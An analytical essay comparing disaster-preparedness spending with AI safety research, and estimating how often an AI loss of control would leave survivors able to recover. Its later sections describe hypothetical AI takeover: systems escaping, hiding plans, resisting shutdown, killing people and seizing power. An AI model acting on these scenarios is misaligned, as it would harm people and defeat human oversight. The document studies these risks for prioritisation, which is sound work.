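Two studies by the same four researchers compare resilience measures with AI safety research. David Denkenberger and Ross Tieman worked for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to feed people when ordinary farming fails. Anders Sandberg worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Joshua Pearce is an engineer at Western University in Canada. The 2021 study is about a loss of electricity and industry, and the 2022 study is about disasters that block sunlight. Both treat AI safety as an alternative use of the money, and the preparations they assess are for disasters other than an AI catastrophe.

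Nobody can measure most of the inputs, so the model uses a range of values for each one. It draws a value from every range, calculates the cost-effectiveness, and repeats this 32,000 times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible results.

### Preparing for a loss of electricity and industry

A severe solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a coordinated cyberattack, or a pandemic that keeps too many workers at home could cut off power across much of the world. Denkenberger and colleagues expect industry to stop without power, and the world stores only a few months of food. They worry that cities and governments would collapse and that civilization might never recover, or might recover with worse values, though they doubt that everyone would die.

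The paper estimates that hardening the grid against solar storms and nuclear electromagnetic pulses would cost $20 billion for the United States and about $100 billion for the world. It also rejects storing several years of food as too costly, and instead proposes a much cheaper programme to help people live without industry until engineers can restore it.

A radio network of ten shortwave stations and 4,000 receivers would cost about $5 million. The stations could transmit across oceans, and each receiver would have its own backup power and could print messages when connected to a laptop and printer. About 80 per cent of the world's people could reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. The equipment would stay unplugged from the grid so that an electromagnetic pulse could not destroy it.

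More of the money would go on writing instructions for the network to broadcast and testing them on untrained people. The instructions would cover making water safe, keeping warm, building wood stoves and hand tools, and converting a car so that an animal can pull it. The rest would pay for response plans, in which governments agree beforehand where to move people who cannot get food or water where they live. Farming without industry yields about 1.3 tonnes of dry crops per hectare a year. The authors think that could feed everyone, but much of the food would be far from the people who need it.

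They ran the calculation with two sets of inputs. Model 1 combines Denkenberger's estimates with a poll of the audience at a 2018 talk on the subject at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Model 2 uses only Sandberg's estimates. The table gives the average of each range.

| Input | Model 1 (poll) | Model 2 (Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $30 million | $50 million |
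| Years for which it stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Yearly chance of a near-total global loss of industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Yearly chance of losing a tenth of industry | 3% | 0.4% |
| Long-term value lost after a global loss | 16% | 7% |
| Long-term value lost after losing a tenth | 13% | 0.4% (the published range implies 0.03%) |
| Share of the damage from a global loss that the programme prevents | 40% | 3% |
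| Share of the damage from losing a tenth that it prevents | 12% | 5% |

Multiplying the averages for a global loss shows roughly how the calculation works. In model 1,

0.3% a year × 25 years × 16% × 40% = 0.48%

or 48 basis points of long-term value for $30 million. With Sandberg's inputs,

0.09% a year × 20 years × 7% × 3% = 0.004%

or about 0.4 basis points for $50 million. The largest disagreement is about how much good the preparations would do. The conference audience thought they would prevent 40 per cent of the damage, while Sandberg put this at 3 per cent.

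The poll is weak evidence for the higher figure. The audience had just heard a presentation about the problem, and they answered in broad bands. Half of them said that a global loss of industry would destroy between 10 and 100 per cent of humanity's long-term potential, and the model uses 30 per cent for that band. It is also unclear how they understood the question. One reader of a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how a percentage loss of "far future potential" relates to a percentage of existential risk, and nobody replied.

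### The AI safety side of the calculation

For AI safety, both studies adapt work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey and a model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which had estimated the effect of donations to an AI safety organisation. The later study, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), gives the inputs. The calculation estimates what one more safety researcher achieves over a career and divides that by the career's cost.

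The model first estimates the existential risk from AI, using two methods. One takes the total existential risk over the next hundred years, on average 16 per cent, and assigns about 26 per cent of it to AI, which gives roughly 4 per cent. The other estimates the AI risk directly, at 8 per cent on average. The first method has two thirds of the weight, so the combined figure is a little over 5 per cent.

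They then suppose that about 500 people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would prevent another 3 per cent of the bad outcomes. Spread over 500 extra researchers, that is 0.006 per cent each. Because returns are logarithmic, the first of the 500 achieves about 1.4 times the average. Each recruit also draws others into the field, so that one person now means 2.3 in the end. Together:

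5.4% × (3% ÷ 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 ≈ 0.001%

One researcher therefore removes about a tenth of a basis point of existential risk. At $6 million per career, removing a basis point costs a little under $60 million. Five hundred careers cost $3 billion, which matches the level of spending at which the paper evaluates the next dollar.

In the notation introduced earlier, $100 million of safety research removes about 0.3 per cent of the AI risk (*f*), compared with 1 per cent in the invented example. The 0.3 per cent depends mainly on a guess that doubling the work prevents 3 per cent of bad outcomes, with a range of 0.1 to 10 per cent. The paper also leaves out the cost of the additional people each recruit attracts, and acknowledges that this may make AI safety look more cost-effective than it is.

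The 2021 study's results for AI safety are about half as favourable as the 2022 study's, so some of its inputs probably differed. The researchers say their changes to the Oxford model roughly doubled its estimate for AI safety and made it much more uncertain. They did not test which AI inputs mattered most, because the Oxford project had already discussed the uncertainties.

### Results for a loss of industry

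The table gives the cost-effectiveness of preparing for a loss of industry as a multiple of that of the next dollar spent on AI safety. The figures in brackets are the authors' "confidence", the share of simulated cases in which preparing was more cost-effective.

| Dollar spent on preparing | Model 1 (poll) | Model 2 (Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|
| Next dollar, with almost nothing spent so far | 5,000 (over 99%) | 20 (99%) |
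| Average over the whole programme | 100 (95%) | 0.2 (76%) |
| Last dollar of the programme | 20 (88%) | 0.05 (50%) |

In both models, the first dollars spent on preparedness do much more good than dollars spent on AI safety, but their results differ for the programme as a whole. With Sandberg's inputs, the average dollar spent on preparedness does a fifth as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, and the last dollar does a twentieth as much.

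The models' estimates of the cost of saving one basis point of long-term value span wide ranges. For the average dollar spent on preparedness, 90 per cent of the results fall between about $33,000 and $250 million in model 1, and between $12.5 million and $1 billion in model 2. For AI safety, they fall between $20 million and $12.5 billion. NunoSempere's range for AI safety was about a tenth as high at both ends, but it is an average over past work, done when the field was smaller.

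In Sandberg's results, preparing does more good than AI safety in 76 per cent of cases but only a fifth as much on average, because a few cases supply most of AI safety's average. For example, suppose preparing always yields 1 unit of good per dollar, while AI safety yields 0.2 in nine cases out of ten and 50 in the tenth. Preparing does better 90 per cent of the time, but AI safety does about five times as much good on average. For Sandberg's ratio of averages to be 0.2, the average for AI safety must be about twice its own 95th percentile, so fewer than one case in twenty supplies most of it.

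Denkenberger and colleagues trust the confidence figures more than the ratio of averages, because a few extreme cases can change the ratio greatly. That concern is fair, but the confidence figures show only how often one option beats the other, regardless of the margin, so a donor who wants to do the most good on average can't rely on them. In model 2, such a donor should give the last dollar to AI safety, even though each option wins half the time.

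The paper also tests how pessimistic the assumptions about preparing must be before AI safety becomes more cost-effective. It moves inputs one after another to the unfavourable end of their ranges. AI safety becomes more cost-effective only when seven inputs are unfavourable at once in model 1, or four in model 2. This test covers only the next dollar spent on preparing, a field that has received almost no funding. For the last dollar in model 2, AI safety is more cost-effective on average without any change to the inputs.

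These confidence figures all assume that the model is right. A draft on the Effective Altruism Forum said that funding preparedness now was better "with 99%-100% confidence", and a reader objected that nobody should believe that. The authors agreed to present the figure as a result of the model, and the published paper adds that uncertainty about the model and its underlying theory would probably lower the confidence.

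### Resilient foods

The 2022 study considers disasters that block the sun, mainly a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Smoke from burning cities could darken the sky for five to ten years. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the survivors would starve if the sun were blocked for five years and they had only current food stores.

Resilient foods are foods that people could still produce in a nuclear winter. Mushrooms grow on wood, factories can turn plant fibre into sugar, and some bacteria make protein from natural gas. Seaweed and crops in simple tropical greenhouses can grow in the remaining sunlight. Unlike a loss of electricity, a nuclear winter would leave most of the world's industry working, so factories could help produce food.

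The programme would pay for research, pilot projects and planning. The average cost is $80 million in one version of the model and $40 million in the other. For comparison, according to the paper, a pilot plant for a new chemical process usually costs $1 million to $20 million, and each of the 15 centres in a large international agricultural research network spends $20 million to $50 million a year.

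The survey model takes several of its inputs from a questionnaire that ALLFED sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight replied, including two of the paper's authors, and four of the eight had ties to ALLFED. Sandberg again supplied the inputs for the other version. The two versions use fairly similar estimates for the chance of nuclear war, at 0.5 to 0.6 per cent a year, and for how much of the damage the programme would prevent, at 30 per cent in the survey and 20 per cent for Sandberg. The estimates differ much more for how much of humanity's long-term potential a nuclear war would destroy, at 42 per cent on average among the respondents and 7 per cent for Sandberg.

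The survey and Sandberg differ most on smaller disasters, which cut world food production by a tenth. The survey's estimate of the long-term damage, based on eight people's answers to one question, is 13 per cent, more than 400 times Sandberg's 0.03 per cent. This input affects the survey model's result more than any other. It is also the most influential input in model 1 of the 2021 study, which used the same 13 per cent even though the survey question was about food rather than electricity.

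| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 400 (98%) | 100 (99%) |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 (92%) | 10 (97%) |
| Last dollar of the programme | 6 (84%) | 3 to 4 (93%) |

Resilient foods are more cost-effective than AI safety at every level of spending in both models, both on average and in most cases. The result for the next dollar changes if three inputs in the survey model, or five in Sandberg's, are all unfavourable at once. Resilient foods cost between about $50,000 and $50 million per basis point in the survey model, and between $125,000 and $3.3 million in Sandberg's. These very low costs depend on the programme's cost estimate, which its authors have since revised.

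### The cost of saving people alive today

The studies also compare the cost of saving a life without counting future generations. They estimate that AI safety research costs between $16 and $12,000 per life saved, assuming that an AI catastrophe would kill nine billion people. Earlier work by Denkenberger and Pearce estimated that preparing for a ten per cent fall in food production would cost $0.20 to $400 per life saved. For comparison, the studies cite a range of $900 to $7,000 for global health charities, from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

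The 2021 study does not directly estimate the cost per life saved by preparing for a loss of industry. From its long-term results, the study infers that this cost would probably be similar to that of AI safety with Sandberg's inputs and lower with the poll's. AI safety would cost more per life saved if many AI catastrophes left people alive but disempowered, because preventing those would save few lives.

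Preparing for smaller food crises, such as one caused by a volcanic eruption or simultaneous crop failures, costs little. That is a good reason to fund it whatever one thinks about AI, and Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that ordinary disaster and aid budgets could pay. A donor concerned with existential risk might then do more good by funding something those budgets would not cover.

### How much of the result comes from neglect

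The next dollar does more good in preparedness than in AI safety largely because so little had been spent on preparedness. ALLFED and its volunteers had put less than $100,000 into preparing for a loss of industry, compared with $3 billion spent on AI safety. Under logarithmic returns, if doubling the spending did equal good in both fields, a dollar would do 30,000 times as much good in preparedness. In Sandberg's model it does only 20 times as much, which implies that doubling preparedness spending does about 1/1,500 as much good as doubling AI safety spending.

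One can reach this kind of conclusion without a simulation. Someone who thinks it is worth spending $3 billion to protect the world from AI must value the world at $3 billion or more. A 1 per cent chance of saving it from something else is then worth at least $30 million. Almost any neglected disaster could pass this test, and passing it is not evidence that the disaster matters as much as AI. Denkenberger and colleagues agree in the forum version of the 2021 study that AI safety is more important and should receive more money in total.

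The logarithmic rule also gives the budget above which AI safety becomes the better choice on average. With Sandberg's estimates, preparing for a loss of industry is 20 times as cost-effective as AI safety at $100,000, but the two are equal at about $2 million. With the poll's inputs, they are equal at about $500 million. For resilient foods, where past spending was just under $1 million, the budget is at least $100 million with Sandberg's inputs and about $400 million with the survey's.

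What counts as past spending therefore matters a great deal. The 2021 study acknowledges earlier spending on farming with fewer industrial inputs and on designs for equipment that a community can build from scratch. It puts the part relevant to disasters at possibly tens of millions of dollars. If that money counts, spending on preparation for a loss of industry has already passed the $2 million mark. The study responds that some cheap steps have still not been taken, such as collecting instructions for hand tools and giving them to governments and radio operators. The case for those steps seems sound, but it depends on the merits of the particular steps rather than on the logarithmic curve.

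### What outside evaluators thought

The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of research, asked three people to assess the 2022 study. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave it an overall score of 40 out of 100. Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgement at the University of Melbourne, gave it 80, and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave it 65. All three rated its relevance to global priorities at 80 or above, and Janzwood called the model an important contribution. Bates thought it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on this paper alone.

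Bates's main complaint was that the study compares resilient foods only with AI safety and never with doing nothing. If the estimate for AI safety were too low, a mediocre food programme would look excellent. The authors replied that they could have used Open Philanthropy's benchmark of $20 billion per basis point, which their estimate for resilient foods beats by a factor of about 10,000. By that benchmark the programme would be worth funding if their estimate is right, but Bates also pointed out that companies might develop the foods anyway. If resilient foods could undercut ordinary food during a price spike, sellers would make a great deal of money, and donors might be paying for something the market would supply.

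Bates also found it absurd on its face that $86 million could prevent around 40 per cent of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war. He thought the money would pay for inventing the foods but not for teaching people to produce them or supplying raw materials, and the estimate assumed that distribution would survive the war. The authors agreed that the cost was probably too low and said they had since raised it, but added that the programme covers only spending before a disaster. A higher cost matters most for the last dollar spent, where the advantage over AI safety was only three to six times. If the same benefit costs ten times as much, the average advantage in the published results falls from 10 or 20 times to 1 or 2.

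The evaluators also questioned the use of marginal dollars. Bates argued that if the money buys an invention, only the dollar that completes the work achieves anything. The authors answered that the programme consists of separate pieces of research, planning and testing, and that cheap early research can show which foods are worth more money. This answer works well for research but less well for something like the radio network, which needs enough receivers to reach people.

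Bates criticized the small survey used for the inputs and described Sandberg's version as another survey with a single respondent. He suspected that Sandberg had seen the other results first. The authors said Sandberg had not, but they accepted that people in a small field read the same few influential works and may converge on similar numbers. Bates also thought the sensitivity test was overconfident because it never moves an input beyond the authors' own range, so it doesn't test what happens if one of those ranges is badly wrong.

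Hanea asked why the model treats nuclear war and AI as independent. The authors agreed that they are not, since AI might control nuclear weapons and a war might destroy the factories that make AI chips. Modelling this was beyond the scope of the paper, as was discounting future benefits, which Bates thought could reverse the result. The authors also said that they compared resilient foods with AI safety to show the merit of resilient foods, and did not mean to take money from AI safety.

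### What has changed since the studies

The 2021 paper describes the AI of its time as able to do one specific task, such as playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The 2022 paper puts spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year. Spending since then has probably brought the total close to the $3 billion assumed in the models. Under the models' rule, the next dollar for AI safety will be worth half as much once the total reaches $6 billion, which would double every multiple in the tables above.

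Higher estimates of AI risk favour AI safety research, because its value rises in proportion to that risk while the value of preparing for nuclear war stays the same. The 2022 study assumes an AI risk of about 5 per cent over a century. If everything else stays the same, the last dollar for resilient foods loses its advantage once that risk reaches about a third in the survey model, or between somewhat under and just over a fifth in Sandberg's model. The next dollar has at least a hundredfold lead, so it keeps its advantage at any probability.

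Advanced AI could also cut short the benefits of preparing. Denkenberger and colleagues expect it either to destroy humanity or to provide much better technology for surviving a food crisis, and in both cases today's preparations would no longer matter. Most versions of the models include 20 to 25 years of benefits, but Sandberg's version for resilient foods includes about 75. If advanced AI arrives in ten years, preparations would deliver roughly half of a 20-year benefit but only about an eighth of a 75-year one. In Sandberg's version, the last dollar spent on resilient foods would then do about half as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, instead of three or four times as much. AI safety researchers who planned long careers would also have less time to work, which offsets part of the difference.

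The costs of preparing are still uncertain. The review *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) sorts the foods into those that rely on proven methods, such as greenhouses, seaweed and moving crops to warmer regions, and those that rely on newer ones. Its research agenda includes economic analyses and trials of rapid deployment, which would show whether tens of millions of dollars are enough to prepare.

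### Why the results do not cover an AI takeover

Neither study models recovery after people lose control of AI. In the AI part of the calculation, a catastrophe causes extinction or permanently destroys humanity's potential, so recovery is impossible. This is equivalent to setting the share of partial losses of control (*r*) at zero and giving refuges no chance of success. The studies therefore assume from the start that preparedness has no value after an AI catastrophe. They mention that people might deliberately shut down electricity to stop a rogue AI, but make no separate estimate for that case.

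Some of their inputs could still help with the missing estimate. Multiplying the damage from a global loss of industry by the share that preparing prevents gives the value saved each time the disaster happens. This comes to 6.4 per cent of long-term value for $30 million using the poll's answers, and 0.2 per cent for $50 million using Sandberg's. Excluding the refuge, the invented example assumed that $100 million of preparedness would save 4 per cent each time a partial loss of control occurred. That is between the two estimates but much closer to the optimistic one. With Sandberg's figure, the resilience measures in the example would save 0.4 basis points instead of 8.

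Even these figures may be too high for AI, because an AI, unlike a solar storm, could monitor radio messages and attack again when engineers reconnect the grid. The radio plan depends on working laptops and printers and on messages that people can trust, and an AI that had spread through computer networks could interfere with both. Food production without industry would probably transfer best to an AI catastrophe, since it needs few computers and would be useful whatever had caused the loss of power.

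## How often a loss of control would leave people able to recover

The value of preparedness depends heavily on *r*, the share of losses of control that are partial and do not end in extinction (*e*) or disempowerment (*d*). No published source estimates *r* directly, but researchers have estimated how many people a takeover would kill, and forecasters have estimated how often an AI failure would become permanent.

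### After a complete takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that there would be about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction if AIs that defied their developers' intentions seized power. He expects such a takeover to kill about half of the people then alive. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he shows how he reached his numbers.

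Most of the extinction risk comes from industrial growth. An AI in charge of the world might expand its industry until it boiled the oceans or consumed the biosphere, and people would die as a side effect unless the AI had some reason to keep them alive. Greenblatt thinks a very weak reason could be enough. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, so the AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

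He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AI would have at least a weak reason. Training might leave it with a little concern for people, or it might expect a reward from other civilizations that care about them. But he sees a 20 per cent chance that a weak reason would fail. The AI might be in a hurry, or rivals might overtake it if it slowed down, or it might simply never get around to such a minor task. That gives

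0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

or about a 70 per cent chance that a weak reason exists and is enough. Greenblatt raises this a little, because the AI might care about people a good deal or might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

Deliberate killing accounts for the rest. An AI unsure of winning might kill people to improve its odds. Greenblatt expects this, together with failed takeover attempts along the way, to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. He adds another 4 per cent for the possibility that an AI actively wants people dead, for instance because training gave it a strange preference about them. Together these come to roughly 25 per cent.

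The other 75 per cent of cases do not count as recovery, because Greenblatt defines takeover as AIs seizing "effectively all power", which leaves the survivors disempowered. For example, he mentions that the AI might keep people alive in a shelter while it destroys the biosphere outside. His estimate therefore divides total losses of control between extinction and disempowerment, at about one to three, and cannot be used to work out how often a loss is only partial.

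A reader who replied to Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader argued that if an AI valued people for their own sake, this would suggest that alignment had mostly worked, and the AI probably would not have taken over. If the chance of caring is 12 per cent rather than 85, the chance that a weak reason saves people falls from about 70 per cent to 10, and most takeovers lead to extinction. The objection is persuasive for an AI that cares a lot, but less so for one that cares slightly, because training could fail to make an AI obedient and still leave it with a slight concern for people.

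Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that present training methods give an AI goals nobody chose, and that people would be an obstacle to almost any such goal or a source of materials for it. They expect a superintelligent AI to use technology that its victims did not know was possible, as happened when the Aztecs faced guns. They expect no second chance, because an AI able to kill everyone would not make the clumsy mistakes that let people stop it. If they are right, *e* is close to 100 per cent and *r* is close to zero. Greenblatt accepts that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them all, but he does not think it nearly certain that an AI would have no such reason.

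The split between extinction and disempowerment after a complete takeover affects the value of preparedness only through refuges, because resilience measures do nothing in either case. In the invented example from the start, if *r* stays at 20 per cent and the other 80 is divided as Greenblatt would divide it, the refuge saves 0.8 basis points of long-term value. If nine in ten complete takeovers end in extinction instead, it saves 2.9. The resilience measures save 8 either way, so the size of *r* matters more than what happens to people after a complete takeover.

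### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied whether an AI with the goal of killing everyone could do it. Vermeer writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that they started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by examining whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change.

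The team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places near the poles, though the team found that industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

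The team concluded that an AI would find it very hard, but not impossible, to cause human extinction. It would need to adopt extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that could cause it, and get people to help while hiding its plans. It would also have to keep running after society collapsed so that it could hunt down the survivors. An AI that attacked before it could keep itself running might kill billions of people and then fail for lack of electricity and spare parts, which would be a partial loss of control.

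The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and a country of nine million surrendered. An AI could likewise take control with few deaths and then bring about extinction by any means, over any length of time. The Observatory also pointed out that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known methods.

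This argument is a good reply to anyone who takes the RAND study as evidence that extinction is unlikely after a total loss of control, but it gives much less reason to think a first attack would succeed. The Dutch regained their freedom after five years because armies outside the Netherlands were still fighting, and an AI that controlled only part of the world would also face opposing forces outside its control. RAND's findings are therefore most useful for partial losses of control, where they suggest that a failed attack would leave survivors in many places.

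How badly damaged the survivors' society would be is a separate question, and a loss of control may kill either few people or almost everyone. People would resist an AI they saw destroying their environment, and it would then have to subdue them almost bloodlessly or eliminate them as a threat. Societies also tend to absorb damage up to a limit and then fail quickly, as when a pandemic fills the hospitals and the death rate jumps. And an AI whose power kept growing might spend little time able to kill half of humanity but not the rest.

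If outcomes divide this way, preparedness loses much of its value even when *r* is high. A society that defeats an AI early and loses few people would probably recover without help, so stored food and radios could add little. If the AI killed nearly everyone, hardly anyone would be left to use them. Preparedness helps most after intermediate damage, which this argument implies would be rare. But the argument covers only what the AI does to people, and much of the damage could come from what people do to stop it.

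### Forecasts of catastrophe and of extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast global disasters and tried to persuade one another. Eighty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. The rest were experts, including about 30 on AI. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Hadshar reports the median forecasts for 2100, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

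| Forecasters and cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but both groups clearly expected most AI catastrophes to leave more than 5,000 people alive. The superforecasters also thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction, which is a reason not to apply survival rates from studies of nuclear war to AI. Forecasters who doubted extinction argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by killing them. Others answered that an AI might need to succeed only once, or that people might die as bystanders in a fight between AIs over resources.

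The forecasts don't support setting *r* at 75 to 82 per cent. Some of the survivors might be living under an AI's control. A bloodless takeover would not count as a catastrophe, and people misusing AI might cause some of the catastrophes that do count. Under the tournament's threshold for extinction, a disaster that left only 500 people alive in a refuge would also count as an extinction, even if their descendants rebuilt civilization.

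*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute from May and June 2026, reports that the median expert gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2 per cent chance if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10 per cent chance if it is rapid. Catastrophe again means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, but the published highlights include no matching forecast for extinction. Experts also give a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a 62 per cent chance by 2050. They evidently expect most serious AI accidents to fall far short of a global disaster.

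Estimates of doom usually leave out recoverable catastrophes. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave their probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100. This would exclude a disaster that killed four billion people if the survivors regained control. The median answer was 25 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, so most of them presumably already took the danger seriously.

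Answers to the question estimate *p* × (*e* + *d*), which reveals neither *p* nor *r*. Even if AI were the only danger, an answer of 25 per cent could come from someone who puts the probability of a loss of control at 26 per cent and thinks almost none would be partial, or from someone who puts it at 50 per cent and thinks half would be partial. The second person has far more reason to fund preparedness.

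Prominent people's public estimates have the same defect. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several, including Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent for extinction and a 25 per cent chance from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover all three outcomes.

More discussion may not settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks examining their differences. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. They still disagreed about, among other things, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. They were much closer on the broader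 question of whether AI would, within a thousand years, cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, which the worried group put at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent. That question mixes recoverable harms with permanent ones, so the answers can't be used to estimate *r* either.

### How an AI's hold could end

The losses of control included in *r* are roughly those that Gruetzemacher classes as extremely costly, but not impossible, to reverse. He gives no probabilities for them, but he says an AI would need data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity to operate worldwide. Losing any of these could cause its control to fail, although some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region.

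A takeover might fail because the AI tries too early. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes, when it has not yet spread copies of itself and still relies on computers that people can find. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon may take a large risk anyway, because waiting might mean losing its only chance. This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a dangerous AI would wait until it was sure to win. But a failed takeover can still be very destructive. Greenblatt notes that an AI with incomplete power has more reason to kill people than one with complete power, because people still threaten it. He also thinks that having more rogue AIs makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from mass death, for example through a pandemic.

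An AI might also take control and then be unable to maintain the hardware it runs on. Chips wear out, and replacing them takes mines, power stations and factories that now need millions of workers. An AI that understood this would keep people working for it, which would be disempowerment rather than a partial loss. The AI is therefore likely to collapse only if it miscalculates or does not care about its own survival. As robots improve, an AI would need fewer human workers, so this kind of collapse is more plausible after a loss of control in the next few years than after one in 2060.

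Competition between AIs could help people or harm them. Rival systems might weaken one another enough for people to regain control. Vermeer has proposed building an AI to hunt down a rogue one, but Gruetzemacher points out that it would probably need as much freedom as its target, which would make it a second system to worry about. Greenblatt sees competition mainly as a danger, because if AIs are racing to expand and cannot make agreements, any that slows down to spare people falls behind.

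Recovery looks easiest when no AI is working against people. Gruetzemacher calls such cases accidental. In one example, many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, as in a sudden stock market crash. Disconnecting the systems ends the incident, and there is no adversary to resume it when the power returns. He also counts as accidental a slower process in which society comes to depend on AI and people lose the skills to manage without it. That kind of loss might involve no collapse, so stored food and radios would do little to reverse it.

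Preparedness would be most clearly needed after a deliberate shutdown. Gruetzemacher would cut off power and production only if the threat exceeded the near-certain catastrophe that the shutdown itself would cause. He mentions that high-altitude nuclear explosions could shut down the infrastructure if nobody could reach the people who control it. Survivors would then have to recover from both the AI's attack and the response to it, so society could be severely damaged even if the AI itself had killed few people. They might also have to manage without the internet for years, because he thinks the surest way to keep a hidden AI contained is to leave networks disconnected or replace the hardware.

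How common these routes are depends largely on how quickly AI improves. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current systems could not cause a loss of control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. If these abilities arrive gradually and unevenly, the first systems to attempt a takeover may have only some of them and are more likely to fail. If AI rapidly improves itself, it could pass through this stage before anyone notices. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, is also concerned about rapid self-improvement. Axios quotes him as expecting a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and as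 saying that most people could then die.

### A range for *r*

The closest published figures come from a report by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, which broke the argument for AI catastrophe into six steps. In one step, AI systems that seek power in unintended ways cause at least $1 trillion of damage. In the next, the problem grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, puts the chance of this disempowerment at 40 per cent once the damage has occurred. A group of superforecasters put it at 5 per cent. Earlier reviewers of his report gave estimates from less than 1 per cent to 95 per cent.

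On these figures, 60 to 95 per cent of trillion-dollar failures do not lead to permanent disempowerment. That range is too high to use as *r*, because $1 trillion is only about 1 per cent of the world's annual output. Many failures of that size would be more like a bad cyberattack than a loss of control, and society would need no special help to recover.

Correcting for this means guessing how many of the failures that stop short of a permanent loss of control are severe. If one in ten is, Carlsmith's estimate implies that 100 failures on a trillion-dollar scale would include 40 permanent losses of control and 6 partial ones, so *r* is 6 out of 46, or 13 per cent. If one in four is, *r* is 27 per cent. With the superforecasters' estimate, the same two assumptions give 66 and 83 per cent. Except in the first row, the table divides the permanent losses between extinction and disempowerment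 in Greenblatt's proportions.

| View | Extinction (*e*) | Disempowerment (*d*) | Partial loss (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Close to 100% | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Carlsmith, one in ten severe | 22% | 65% | 13% |
| Carlsmith, one in four severe | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Superforecasters, one in four severe | 4% | 13% | 83% |

The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from almost zero to about 80 per cent. The superforecasters made their estimates in 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI, and Carlsmith was not much persuaded by their written arguments. A working range of 10 to 30 per cent seems reasonable for someone who takes the risk of takeover seriously but is not sure it would succeed. That range includes the 20 per cent used in the invented example, where preparedness and prevention were almost equally cost-effective.

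People who disagree about *r* may still agree about the value of resilience measures, which depends on *p* × *r*, the overall chance of a partial loss. Carlsmith's figures imply about a 14 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar failure by 2070, and the superforecasters' imply about 10 per cent. Multiplying each by *r*, the share of failures that stop short of permanent disempowerment, gives 8 per cent for Carlsmith and 9.5 per cent for the superforecasters. If they also agreed about how many of those failures are severe, they would value stored food and backup communications almost equally. They disagree mainly about permanent disempowerment, which Carlsmith considers about ten times as likely as the superforecasters do, and that mostly affects how much they should spend on prevention.

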